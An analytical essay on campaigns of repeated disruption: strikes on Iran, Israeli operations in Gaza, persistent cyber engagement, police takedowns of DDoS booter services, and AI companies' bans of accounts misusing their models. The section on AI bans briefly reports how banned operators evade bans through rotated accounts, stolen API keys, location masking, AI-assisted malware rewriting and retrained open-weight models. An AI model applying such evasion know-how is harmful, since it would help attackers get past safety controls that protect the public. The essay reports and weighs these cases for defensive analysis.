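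Events since then mostly support her on this point. In late November Trump described Iran's military as "decimated", according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*. A week later the shipping analysts Kpler reported that attacks on vessels in and around the strait were at their highest since May.

Iran might not close the strait after every limited strike. It left the strait open during 12 days of bombing in June 2025 and closed it only in a war that killed its leader. Yacoubian counters that Iran has since discovered how well disrupting the strait works. The November exchange over Qeshm and Bahrain cannot settle the question, because Iran was already restricting most traffic.

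Yacoubian also argues that repeated attacks give Iran more reason to want a bomb. She thinks its leaders may already have concluded that even a crude device would protect them. Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026) describes a shift in Iran's nuclear doctrine from "calculated latency", in which a state could build a bomb but does not, to "calculated ambiguity". This shift would fit Yacoubian's account, but it does not show that Iran has decided to build a weapon.

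The threat of further strikes also gives Iran a reason to keep inspectors away. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the IAEA probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he believes this, an inspection report would help an attacker choose its next targets. Saddam had a similar reason for secrecy. Repeated strikes can therefore deprive the attacker of the information it needs to decide when to strike again.

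### The case for striking again

Supporters of repeated strikes can accept that Iran will rebuild and that its leaders will want a bomb more than before, but they argue that wanting a bomb is much less dangerous than having one. The Begin Doctrine, named after the Israeli prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid, is based on this idea. It holds that Israel must not let a hostile state in the region acquire nuclear weapons. After the 2025 war, the Israeli defence minister, Israel Katz, announced an "enforcement plan" to keep control of the air and prevent Iran from restoring its nuclear and missile programmes.

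Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, defended the 2026 war in similar terms. He said victory means that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, whether for lack of money or lack of equipment. He praised Trump for not leaving the problem to a later president. Levy notes that politicians are normally tempted to do that, since they face the consequences of a war themselves but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors.

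On this view, each year without an Iranian bomb is a gain even if nothing is settled, because the government might fall or change course in the meantime. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* lists a change of regime, or an agreement like the one that ended Libya's nuclear programme, among the reasons to wait instead of attacking. But if waiting would let the target finish a weapon first, the same possibilities are a reason to delay the programme by force.

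The record offers some support. Neither Iraq nor Syria ever obtained a bomb, and the IAEA saw no repairs at Iran's damaged plants for 16 months. Trump says Iran's air defences no longer exist. He has named Pickaxe Mountain, another nuclear site, as the next target, because the Iranians "can't do anything about it".

Schram's theory also allows for deterrence by denial, if a state can wreck its rivals' nuclear programmes consistently and at almost no cost. He thinks this would be hard, because rivals may learn to protect their programmes or accept enormous sacrifices. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that Pakistanis would eat grass to pay for a bomb.

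Iran has suffered heavy losses and still refuses to give up its uranium. Washington has come to rely on the blockade. Rubio said in November that the economic pain the blockade was causing made further military action unnecessary.

### When the next strike becomes too dangerous

The strategy fails if the target can obtain something that makes the next strike too dangerous. In the oilfield example, hassling is better than war only while an operation costs less than 0.25. If the rising state could retaliate hard enough to push the cost above that, its opponent would have to choose between war and giving way. Nuclear weapons would raise the cost of war too, so the opponent would have to give way.

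North Korea shows how the opportunity to strike a growing adversary can pass. American officials debated a strike on its nuclear facilities in 1994. In 2006 two former Pentagon officials, William Perry and Ashton Carter, urged President Bush to destroy North Korean missiles at their test sites. Military Strategy Magazine treats their proposal as a recent example of preventive thinking. The United States did not attack either time, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and any strike since then would have risked nuclear retaliation.

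Iran's hold on the strait is a weaker form of protection. It makes an attack expensive for the whole world, but it also hurts Iran, because the American blockade cuts off most of Iran's exports. It did not prevent the strike on Qeshm, but it may have helped to prevent a larger one. The Associated Press reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was a "step away" from ordering new attacks but did not go ahead without American support. His office denied the report.

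A bomb would protect Iran far better. The chance that Iran obtains one in a given year is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that without strikes Iran has a 20 per cent chance of trying and an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, so the overall risk is 10 per cent. If strikes triple the chance of an attempt to 60 per cent but cut its chance of success to 10 per cent, the overall risk falls to 6 per cent. If Iran responds by hiding the work, and an attempt then has a 25 per cent chance of success, the overall risk rises to 15 per cent. Yacoubian's argument is mainly about the chance of an attempt and Rubio's is mainly about the chance of success, so both could be right about the effect they describe.

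The time Iran would need to rebuild Natanz and Fordow has little bearing on this risk, because it would not have to rebuild them first. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is a short technical step from weapons grade, and a much smaller hidden plant could finish enriching it. Removing the existing stock would therefore reduce the danger more than another raid on the damaged sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, has ruled this out, saying that not "a single particle" of enriched material will leave the country. While the stock's location remains unknown, the striking side has to detect every attempt at further enrichment in time to stop it, because a single success would be enough for Iran.

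## Repeated takedowns online, from attack services to misused AI accounts

Most online harm comes in many small incidents, such as attacks on websites, so a police campaign against online crime can fail often and still be worthwhile. A strategy of repeated strikes on Iran, by contrast, would be defeated if Iran built a single nuclear bomb. Researchers can also count some online incidents week by week, which lets them measure regrowth far more precisely than anyone has in Gaza or Iran.

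### Persistent engagement

Since 2018, US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, has operated continuously against hostile hackers under a doctrine called persistent engagement. Unlike Stuxnet, which was aimed at one plant, these operations have no single target and no planned end. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed the theory behind the doctrine, argue that states are in "constant contact" online because their networks are always connected. Since an adversary can act at any moment, they argue, a state that waits for a serious attack before responding gives up the initiative.

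Unlike Inbar and Shamir, Fischerkeller and Harknett also expect the competition to become more predictable over time, if both sides want to avoid war. They borrow the idea of tacit bargaining from the strategist Thomas Schelling, and think repeated action and reaction will show each side what the other will tolerate. For example, if American operators disabled a rival's servers whenever it attacked a hospital, but left its ordinary spying alone, the rival could learn the rule without a treaty.

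In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, a Lawfare article, Healey and Snyder (2026) accept that disrupting adversaries may be a sound way to operate, but argue that it doesn't lead to the expected equilibrium. A stable system needs something that counteracts escalation, as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature. Empires stop expanding when projecting power any farther from home costs too much, and arms races calm down when defence is cheaper than attack. Healey and Snyder find nothing similar in cyberspace.

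They also doubt that rivals can learn limits from each other's conduct, because each side thinks its own operations are acceptable and the other's are treacherous. According to US intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he blamed the United States for the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. In the response curves fitted to Gaza, mistaken blame like this would raise a side's curve, because that side would be answering damage the other never inflicted. The exchange would still settle, but at a higher level of hostility. It would spiral only if the replies also became disproportionate. Healey and Snyder fear that emotion and bias will make replies disproportionate, but they offer no measurements.

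The risk of escalation also depends on the rivals' aims. Escalation is rarely worthwhile when each side only wants to gain what it can within accepted bounds, but if one side seeks dominance, the other has more reason to take risks to avoid submitting. Healey and Snyder quote a Pentagon official who said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain".

After eight years, they report no obvious reduction in hostile activity and say its consequences keep getting worse. This is fairly strong evidence against the prediction of stability, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the operations prevent some attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them and some successes may be secret. In 2018 Healey asked how long the doctrine would need and what would count as failure, because without an answer its supporters could always ask for a little more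 aggression. He and Snyder also point out that one of the steepest falls in hostile activity followed political pressure. The Obama administration began publicly pressing China over the theft of trade secrets in 2013, and China later cut back such operations drastically.

### Police action against attack services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services known as "booters" sell these attacks to people with few technical skills for about $20 a month with unlimited use. Customers use the attacks to disconnect opponents from online games, among other things. Police believe most customers are minors.

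On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American and British police arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized once. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Assessing the Aftermath* by comparing four sets of weekly attack counts from July 2021 to June 2023. Two sets came from decoy servers, one from customers of the security company NETSCOUT and one from totals the booters published themselves. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how far attacks fell below the level expected from the trend and the season.

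Vu and colleagues conclude that the first wave reduced attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, and that the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The coefficients in the individual models imply a wider range, with falls of 39 and 43 per cent in the two decoy counts, 16 per cent in the relevant type of attack that NETSCOUT observed, and 13 per cent in the booters' own totals. The second wave had no clear effect on any of these four measures.

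Even the effect of the first wave is uncertain, because attacks often fall around Christmas. There was no such takedown at Christmas 2021, but in one of the decoy counts and in the NETSCOUT data, the models estimate that attacks fell about as much then as a year later. The other two counts show no significant fall in 2021. So the seizures probably had some effect, but the estimates may include the usual holiday drop.

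Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, after a median absence of 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. But most customers did not return, and the new sites received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks recovered anyway, because smaller booters opened and the two largest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

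The operators also seem to have learned from the first seizure. Booters returning after the first wave took a median of eight hours to get back online after registering a new domain. The nine booters seized twice took a median of one hour the second time, though the samples are too small for a reliable statistical test. The share of seized domains registered in the United States, where the FBI could most easily reach them, fell from 88 to 69 per cent between the two waves.

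### Which losses lasted longest

Earlier actions against booters hit different parts of the business. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effects of some of them with a similar model. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall in attacks by its length to estimate roughly how many attacks were prevented, in weeks of normal activity.

| Action | Main target | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
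|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | Advertising | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | People | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser seized, April 2018 | One large service and its operators | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | People | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| 15 domains seized and three arrests, December 2018 | Websites and people | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
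| 49 domains seized, December 2022 | Websites and people | 13–43% | Up to 6 weeks | 0.8–2.6 |
| 13 domains seized, May 2023 | Websites | No clear fall | None | None |

The first five rows probably make the actions look too effective. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level and then matched them to known events, so an action that changed nothing would not appear. Some events also came close together, such as the HackForums closure, which came seven weeks after the arrest of vDOS's operators. The researchers find no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases.

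Differences between countries make some of the links between takedowns and attack numbers more convincing. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell significantly in the United States, Germany, France and Poland but not in Russia, where users had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks also did not fall significantly in Britain, which is harder to explain. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably as revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

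Websites and domains were the easiest to replace. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a summary of another study of the December 2018 seizures, describes a booter that had registered a spare domain in advance. Within three days, the new site was among the world's million most visited. The seizures also did not target the badly configured third-party servers that booters use to amplify their attacks.

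Losing a payment method did more lasting damage. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of vDOS's former PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to a study by Brunt and others that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

The longest fall in attacks followed the closure of the HackForums market. HackForums was the largest hacking forum of its time, and booters had relied on it for advertising. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in April 2018, and the trade dispersed into separate chat channels. Rebuilding a place where new customers could find booters was harder than buying a new domain, which took minutes.

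Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave of 2022, 23 never came back, and one operator advertised for programming work. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may mostly drive out the less committed operators. If so, each wave leaves the police with a more determined group, which could explain why the second wave achieved so little.

Warnings to customers have some of the best evidence behind them. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts that told people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The comparison with America makes this more persuasive than a before-and-after count. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect vanished shortly after they stopped.

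The change in attitudes may have lasted longer than the drop in attacks. Around 2018, HackForums users mostly dismissed British police as unskilled. In 2023 they were more afraid of arrest and less likely to think booters were legal. The NCA had also set up fake booters, so customers could no longer be sure who ran a new site. Nobody can attribute the change to one operation, and attacks recovered despite it.

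Larger criminal enterprises can also return quickly. LockBit, a ransomware group that extorted money by locking victims' files, resurfaced one week after Operation Cronos, an international police operation in 2024. Vu and colleagues report when it returned but don't count its victims before and after, so it is unclear whether the group was as dangerous as before. Botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, can persist even after their operators lose control. Defenders cut off the operators of the Conficker botnet by redirecting its traffic, but millions of machines were still infected years later.

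### Bans on AI accounts

AI developers control the servers that run their models, so unlike the police, they can close an account without a court order or help from a foreign government. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company finds misuse of Claude, its AI model, through automated tools, its own staff, outside partners and public sources. Another company may notice the misuse before the developer does. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

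AI companies have banned many accounts for misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned in that time.

A banned operator loses access to the model but keeps everything else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles and attracted little observable attention from real readers. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation, but the ban could not delete the articles or the sites' social media accounts. Banned hackers likewise keep their stolen data and software, which may include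 free programs such as PentAGI that organise the steps of an attack.

The clearest evidence that operators return after a ban comes from OpenAI's October 2025 report, which describes "recidivism" by an influence operation that was probably Russian. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different stages. A ban by one company may therefore block only some of the models an operator uses.

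Other operators use several accounts so that losing one will not stop them. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. After banning them, Anthropic expected the people behind the operation to open new ones, so it built tools to recognise their behaviour. Such tools might shorten the time before the next ban, even if the operator can still register again. Location checks are also easy to evade. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but employees of Iranian state propaganda bodies got in with foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location.

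Some attackers don't need accounts of their own because they use stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that software uses to reach a model, and the developer bills the key's owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. Another group stole one company's keys, then tried similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in four days. Criminal resellers replace each stolen key when its allowance runs out, much as a booter replaces a seized domain.

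AI can also shorten the time attackers need to rebuild other tools. Anthropic says a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time with each new detection because attackers had to rebuild the malware by hand. Anthropic warns that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can produce them.

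The companies report all these figures themselves and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable cases, not typical misuse. Neither company gives the share of banned operators who return, or how long they take to do so. A developer also benefits from appearing vigilant. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) exposed fake accounts, probably run from China, that opposed new data centres or made false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting both messages.

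Anthropic investigated a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers, who independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Their confirmation is good evidence that the operation existed, but it doesn't show that the ban reduced its output. In the booter studies, researchers could count attacks after each takedown, but there is no comparable count of what banned AI users did next.

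### Models that run without an account

A ban works only while the user depends on the developer's servers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer then has no account or key to cancel and does not see the prompts. A website can stop offering the file, but existing copies will still work. The user can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

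Developers of open-weight models can still act before release, by testing what a model can do or by not publishing it. After release, defenders have to target other parts of an attacker's operation, such as the social media accounts that spread propaganda or the websites that collect stolen data.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasised Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines. Yet the two campaigns it exposed in June used ChatGPT. OpenAI could not determine why, but some operators may still find ChatGPT better or more convenient, even though OpenAI can ban them. If that advantage disappears, banned users will have little reason to return, and a fall in bans could mean that misuse has moved where the companies can't see it rather than declined.

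### Keeping harm down by permanent effort

The researchers who measured the booter takedowns do not expect to eliminate the trade. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, they write that this is "not a battle with a single victory point" and propose pushing the services back "wave after wave". They would count it a success if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became a niche service for committed criminals. Police could measure progress towards that goal, whereas Healey could find no such measurable goal in persistent engagement.

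To keep attacks down by seizures alone, police would need almost nine waves a year if each worked for six weeks. More frequent waves might also achieve less, since the one in May 2023 came less than five months after the first and had no clear effect. It may be more realistic to aim for short reductions when attacks are most common, such as during school holidays. In December 2024 police seized another 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. Adverts cost much less than seizures, but the British ones worked only while the NCA kept paying for them.

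Account bans probably also keep misuse below the level it would otherwise reach, though nobody has measured by how much. Reducing average misuse is a reasonable goal for spam, scams and attacks on gamers, where each incident does limited harm. It is a poor goal for biological misuse, which Anthropic also tries to detect, because one successful attack could do more harm than years of bans had prevented.

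## How campaigns of repeated disruption have ended

Police can keep taking down booters as long as someone funds the work. Wars cost far more, and most campaigns of repeated disruption against armed enemies have eventually stopped or turned into something else. The adversary may give up, settle, collapse, or gain protection that makes further strikes too dangerous. The attacker may tire of the effort, or lose patience and start a much larger war.

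| How the campaign ends | Example | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary gives up | Italian militants accept shorter sentences in return for information, 1980s | Police used the information to dismantle their groups |
| The sides settle | Egypt and Israel sign a peace treaty, 1979 | They have not fought a war since |
| The adversary collapses | British troops help to rout the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, 2000 | The civil war ended in 2002 |
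| The adversary gains a shield | North Korea tests a nuclear device, 2006 | Its opponents have had to deter it instead |
| The striking side tires | Israel leaves southern Lebanon, 2000 | Attacks fell sharply, but Hezbollah kept arming |
| The striking side escalates | The United States invades Iraq, 2003 | Saddam Hussein fell and an insurgency began |

### Almog's theory of cumulative deterrence

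Inbar and Shamir promised only periods of quiet. In an earlier article in Parameters, the US Army War College's quarterly, the retired Israeli general Doron Almog proposed a way for a long series of limited victories to end a conflict (2004). He called it cumulative deterrence.

Nuclear deterrence in the Cold War had to work every time, but the kind Almog describes fails repeatedly, and each time the state defeats the attack and adds to its record. Bahadur (2013), a retired Indian air force officer, compares this to banking the results of past engagements. In Kirchofer's account, the adversary comes to expect retaliation, loses hope of destroying the state soon and moderates its attacks. Its supporters then look for other ways to get what they want. This resembles what criminologists call specific deterrence, in which offenders learn from their own punishment.

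The theory depends on the adversary retaining the lesson of each round. Suppose each round cuts the adversary's violence by a fifth. If the reductions last, 11 per cent of the violence is left after ten rounds. If half of each reduction wears off before the next round, 35 per cent is left. If all of it wears off, the tenth round achieves no more than the first.

The hope behind the theory is much older. In 1923 the Zionist leader Ze'ev Jabotinsky wrote that Arab leadership would pass to moderates once the Arabs despaired of breaching an "iron wall" of Jewish strength. Both men had an endpoint in mind, but neither could say how many victories it would take to reach it.

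### Israel and its neighbours

Egypt and Jordan fought Israel several times before making peace, Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994. The Australian Army Research Centre sees a paradox in this, since each new war was a failure of deterrence but each Israeli victory strengthened it.

The order of events fits the theory less well. Lieberman points out that Israel's victory in 1956 deterred Egypt for 11 years, while its far larger victory in 1967 did so for only a few months. He attributes the difference to Israel withdrawing from the Sinai peninsula after the first war but staying there after the second, which gave Egypt a reason to keep fighting. Egypt got Sinai back under the peace treaty. Syria also lost in 1967 and failed to win its territory back in 1973, but it never signed a treaty, and Israel kept the Golan Heights. Defeat may have convinced Egypt that it could not recover Sinai by force,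 but Egypt also needed an offer worth accepting before it would make peace.

These were also full-scale wars, so they provide little evidence about limited operations. Israel had tried limited operations first. In February 1955 it raided Egyptian positions in Gaza. The raid humiliated President Nasser, but he kept up the pressure on Israel because, according to Lieberman, he thought Israel was bluffing about going to war.

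### Israel and armed groups

Among armed groups, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) is the case that best supports Almog's argument. Israeli pressure on Jordan contributed to King Hussein's decision to drive the PLO out in 1970, and Israel forced it out of Lebanon in 1982. In 1988 the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, renounced terrorism, though much less in practice than in words. The Oslo Accords followed in the 1990s, and by 1999 violence had fallen to its lowest level since they were signed.

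A year later the second Palestinian uprising began. According to Kirchofer, Palestinian officials had told Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security service, that they were jailing Hamas members only because their people believed they would get a state. The officials said they would stop when that belief was gone. The PLO wanted political concessions from Israel in return for its restraint, and when the two sides could not agree on them, decades of accumulated defeats did not contain the violence. Kirchofer concludes that military means can manage a conflict for a long time but can only help prepare for its resolution.

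Hezbollah stayed mostly quiet for 17 years after the 2006 war. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said soon afterward that he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers if he had known what would follow. But Hezbollah used the quiet to rearm, and it opened fire on Israel the day after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Hamas had been through four main rounds of fighting with Israel before that attack, which should have made it more cautious than ever if the deterrent effect of defeats accumulates.

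Lieberman thinks that cumulative deterrence makes matters worse by drawing the state into what he calls an attrition trap. A weaker group wins by outlasting its opponent, so a long exchange of limited blows suits it. The blows destroy equipment but don't show that the state is willing to risk a ground war. In his view, good defences make the trap worse, because Iron Dome made each round tolerable and let Israel put off the harder ground war. He recommends a large ground offensive to defeat whatever strategy the group relies on, followed by a prompt withdrawal.

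Lieberman's cases support this only in part. The invasion that expelled the PLO from Lebanon in 1982 led to an 18-year occupation, during which Hezbollah emerged. He counts that occupation as a failure to stop in time, but a government can rarely be sure beforehand that it will stop in time. He also classes Israel's operations in Lebanon in 1993 and 1996 as failed ground manoeuvres, although both relied on aircraft and artillery. Reclassifying them would help his argument, but it shows how much his result depends on how he classifies a small number of wars.

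### What the statistics show

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, studied a much larger sample of armed groups in general, covering 648 that existed between 1968 and 2006. About 62 per cent had ended. They set aside groups that had splintered, because the members usually carried on in other violent organisations, and sorted the remaining 268 by the main reason they ended. The last column of the table also includes the roughly 134 splintered groups.

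| Main reason | What it covers | Share of the 268 | Share with splintered groups included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | The group turns to non-violent means, with or without a formal settlement | 43% | About 29% |
| Policing | Police or intelligence agencies arrest or kill key members | 40% | About 27% |
| Victory | The group's aims come about, even if others achieved them | 10% | About 7% |
| Military force | Armed forces kill or capture key members | 7% | About 5% |
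| Splintering | Members join or found other violent groups | Excluded | About 33% |

The last column matters to a state planning repeated strikes. If a group breaks up under pressure and its members regroup under another name, the state has gained something but will probably have to strike again.

Periodic air strikes count as military force, the rarest ending. The RAND study gives the example of 1998, when the United States fired cruise missiles at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. The strikes had no discernible effect on al-Qaeda.

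The low figure doesn't refute Almog, because RAND lists only one main reason for each group's end. In his theory, the blows end a conflict by making the adversary willing to negotiate, and RAND would count such a case as ending through politics. RAND accepts that coercion can push groups toward politics by making violence too dangerous and unproductive. Other pressures can too. The FMLN, a left-wing rebel movement in El Salvador, began to disarm in 1992 after the Soviet collapse had reduced its outside support.

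The averages also come mostly from tiny organisations, since nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, few enough for police to arrest one by one. According to the RAND study's summary, nearly half of the groups involved in an insurgency ended in a negotiated settlement, 25 per cent in victory and 19 per cent in military defeat, though a later chapter gives 25 per cent for military defeat. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time. Hamas is much more like these large groups than like the typical group in the sample.

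Groups with narrow goals were more likely to end through politics. The implication for Hamas is unclear. RAND classified Hamas as primarily nationalist because it seeks the liberation of Palestine. A state can often offer some territory to a movement that wants it, but there is much less to bargain over if the movement wants the state's whole territory. Hamas's leaders have at various times considered a long truce and called for Israel's destruction.

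*How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Libicki, covers 89 insurgencies. Of the 73 that had ended, governments won 28, lost 26 and reached a mixed result in 19. Against large rebel movements, governments have therefore won outright more often than the 7 per cent figure suggests, but they have lost almost as often as they have won. The 2008 study also found that no religious group had ended in victory, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, and the Islamist movement Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024.

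### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the clearest case in which the side carrying out the strikes escalated against a weak adversary. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States, Britain and France barred Iraqi aircraft from the north of the country to protect the Kurds. In 1992 they extended the ban to the south, where Saddam Hussein's forces were attacking Shia communities. UN sanctions limited Iraq's income, and UN inspectors found and destroyed much of its remaining weapons programme.

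Larger strikes also took place during the years of patrols. In 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters after a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. It fired more in 1996, when Iraqi troops moved into the Kurdish city of Erbil. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in a dispute over weapons inspections. From then on Iraq regularly fired at the patrols, and American and British aircraft bombed its air defences in return. This went on for more than four years, and Iraq did not shoot down any piloted aircraft in that time.

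The policy worked by its own limited standard. Iraq moved troops towards the Kuwaiti border in 1994 but pulled them back when American reinforcements arrived, and it did not attack Kuwait again. The Kurds governed themselves. The southern zone protected people less well, because Iraqi ground forces could still operate there, and the government drained the marshes where many of its opponents lived. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, but also that Saddam had hoped to revive his programmes once sanctions were gone, so Iraq was contained only while the pressure lasted.

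The pressure was becoming harder to maintain. France left the northern patrols in 1996 and the southern ones in 1998, and support for sanctions weakened as ordinary Iraqis suffered under them. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official American policy. The campaign now had an endpoint that limited strikes could not achieve, and Saddam had less reason to cooperate because compliance might not keep him in power.

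After inspectors left Iraq in 1998, American officials had little reliable evidence of how well the policy was working. The attacks of September 2001 made them far less willing to accept this uncertainty. Five months before the invasion, Morgan (2002) argued in *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East* that Saddam was "not beyond deterring". The United States invaded in March 2003, although inspectors had returned the previous November and found no stockpiles.

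The striking side's tolerance for risk had changed, although Iraq had not grown stronger and no strike had become too dangerous to carry out. The policy set no limit on how much uncertainty was acceptable. The war that followed killed more than 4,400 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Record (2004) objected in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* that preventive war also ran against American traditions and alienated old allies.

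### Gaza after October 2023

Israel also escalated, but after a disaster had already happened. Some Israelis had expected the escalation. After the 2021 round of fighting, Gordon predicted in *How Continuing to "Mow the Grass" Might Lead to Israel's Reoccupation* (2021) that citizens would tire of temporary quiet and demand lasting security, and that reoccupying part or all of Gaza would then be the only feasible choice. She noted that militants had fired more than 20,000 rockets from Gaza in 16 years and none from the West Bank, which Israel controlled.

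After the October attack Israel declared that it would destroy Hamas's military power and end its rule. The Miryam Institute's *POLICY MEMO*, written during the war, welcomed this as the first time Israel had committed to permanently dismantling an enemy's capabilities. It estimated that Israel was more than 70 per cent of the way to destroying Hamas as an army.

By late 2026 Israel had killed most of Hamas's pre-war leaders and destroyed nearly all of its rockets. It had also extended its control of Gaza from just over half at the October 2025 ceasefire to about two-thirds, according to Soha's *Israel*. But Hamas still ruled the rest. The Israeli prime minister's office said in November that Hamas had "not surrendered a single weapon", according to JNS's *Israel* (2026). An Israeli military agency added that Hamas was demanding about $3,200 from merchants per truck of commercial goods.

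A negotiated end looked possible in the summer. On 31 July Hamas said it had agreed to disarm if Israel stopped fighting and withdrew, according to Naharnet's *Hamas agrees to disarm if Israel ends hostilities, withdraws from Gaza* (2026). The plan came from the Board of Peace, which President Trump set up to oversee Gaza. Under its 15 points, as described in Yeni Şafak's *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire*, Palestinians would collect the weapons and would not give them to Israel. Israeli troops would leave in stages, each beginning only after the previous one had been verified. Al-Monitor's *Hamas agrees to disarm* (2026) reports that Hamas officials spoke of "storing" the weapons, which leaves open who could later retrieve them.

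Netanyahu rejected the plan on 9 August and insisted that Hamas disarm completely before any Israeli withdrawal. This is a commitment problem like the one between rising and established states. Once Hamas disarms, it cannot make Israel leave, but if Israel leaves first, it would have to fight its way back in to enforce disarmament. The plan's stages would reduce what either side risks at each step, but they require a verifier both sides trust.

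They also need another government to take over. The Palestinian committee chosen to run Gaza has been stuck in Egypt since January 2026, and Yeni Şafak reports that Israel will not admit it until Hamas begins to disarm. American officials say that Israel's refusal to allow new institutions is helping to keep Hamas in control, according to World Israel News' *Israeli defense chief threatens new Gaza op if Hamas refuses to disarm* (2026). Coughlin (2026) blames Hamas in *Hamas’s failure to disarm is seriously tarnishing President Trump’s legacy*, and Israeli officials suspect Hamas of playing for time. They may be right, but Israel has not accepted the steps that would test their suspicion.

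On 29 November Israel's cabinet approved a trial deployment of an international force whose only task is to disarm Hamas. The full force is meant to have 20,000 foreign soldiers. According to Soha, the first few hundred, from Morocco and Uganda, might arrive in January 2027. Israel Katz, the defence minister, has threatened a new offensive, which would force about a million people to move south, if Hamas keeps its weapons.

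Israel has a declared endpoint and has weakened Hamas far more than in any earlier round, but it has neither removed Hamas nor reached a settlement with it, and its strikes continue. Netanyahu and Katz said that Israeli forces had killed about 80 Hamas members in a month. Gaza's health ministry counts at least 1,720 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began, about ten times as many as Israeli forces killed in the 2012 operation. Yeni Şafak puts the total killed since October 2023 at more than 74,000.

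### Whether a campaign needs an endpoint

Inbar and Shamir wrote in The Jerusalem Post that people who ask when the violence will end "have psychological difficulties digesting the facts". In *‘Mowing the grass’ in Gaza*, published by JISS in 2018, Inbar also warned against conquering all of Gaza, partly because Israel would then have to look after the people there. Pursuing an impossible endpoint may prolong a war, or lead a government to reject a tolerable arrangement because it falls short of victory.

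Policing seems to offer only limited support for the idea that repeated disruption needs no endpoint. Nobody expects the police to abolish burglary or calls them a failure because they will be needed next year. But police usually work inside a political order that most residents accept, courts decide what happens to the people they arrest, and residents can vote for a different policy. Gazans have no such say over Israeli strikes. Burglars also don't use quiet years to build an army, as an armed group can. When a criminal organisation becomes strong enough to threaten the state, governments stop treating it as routine police work.

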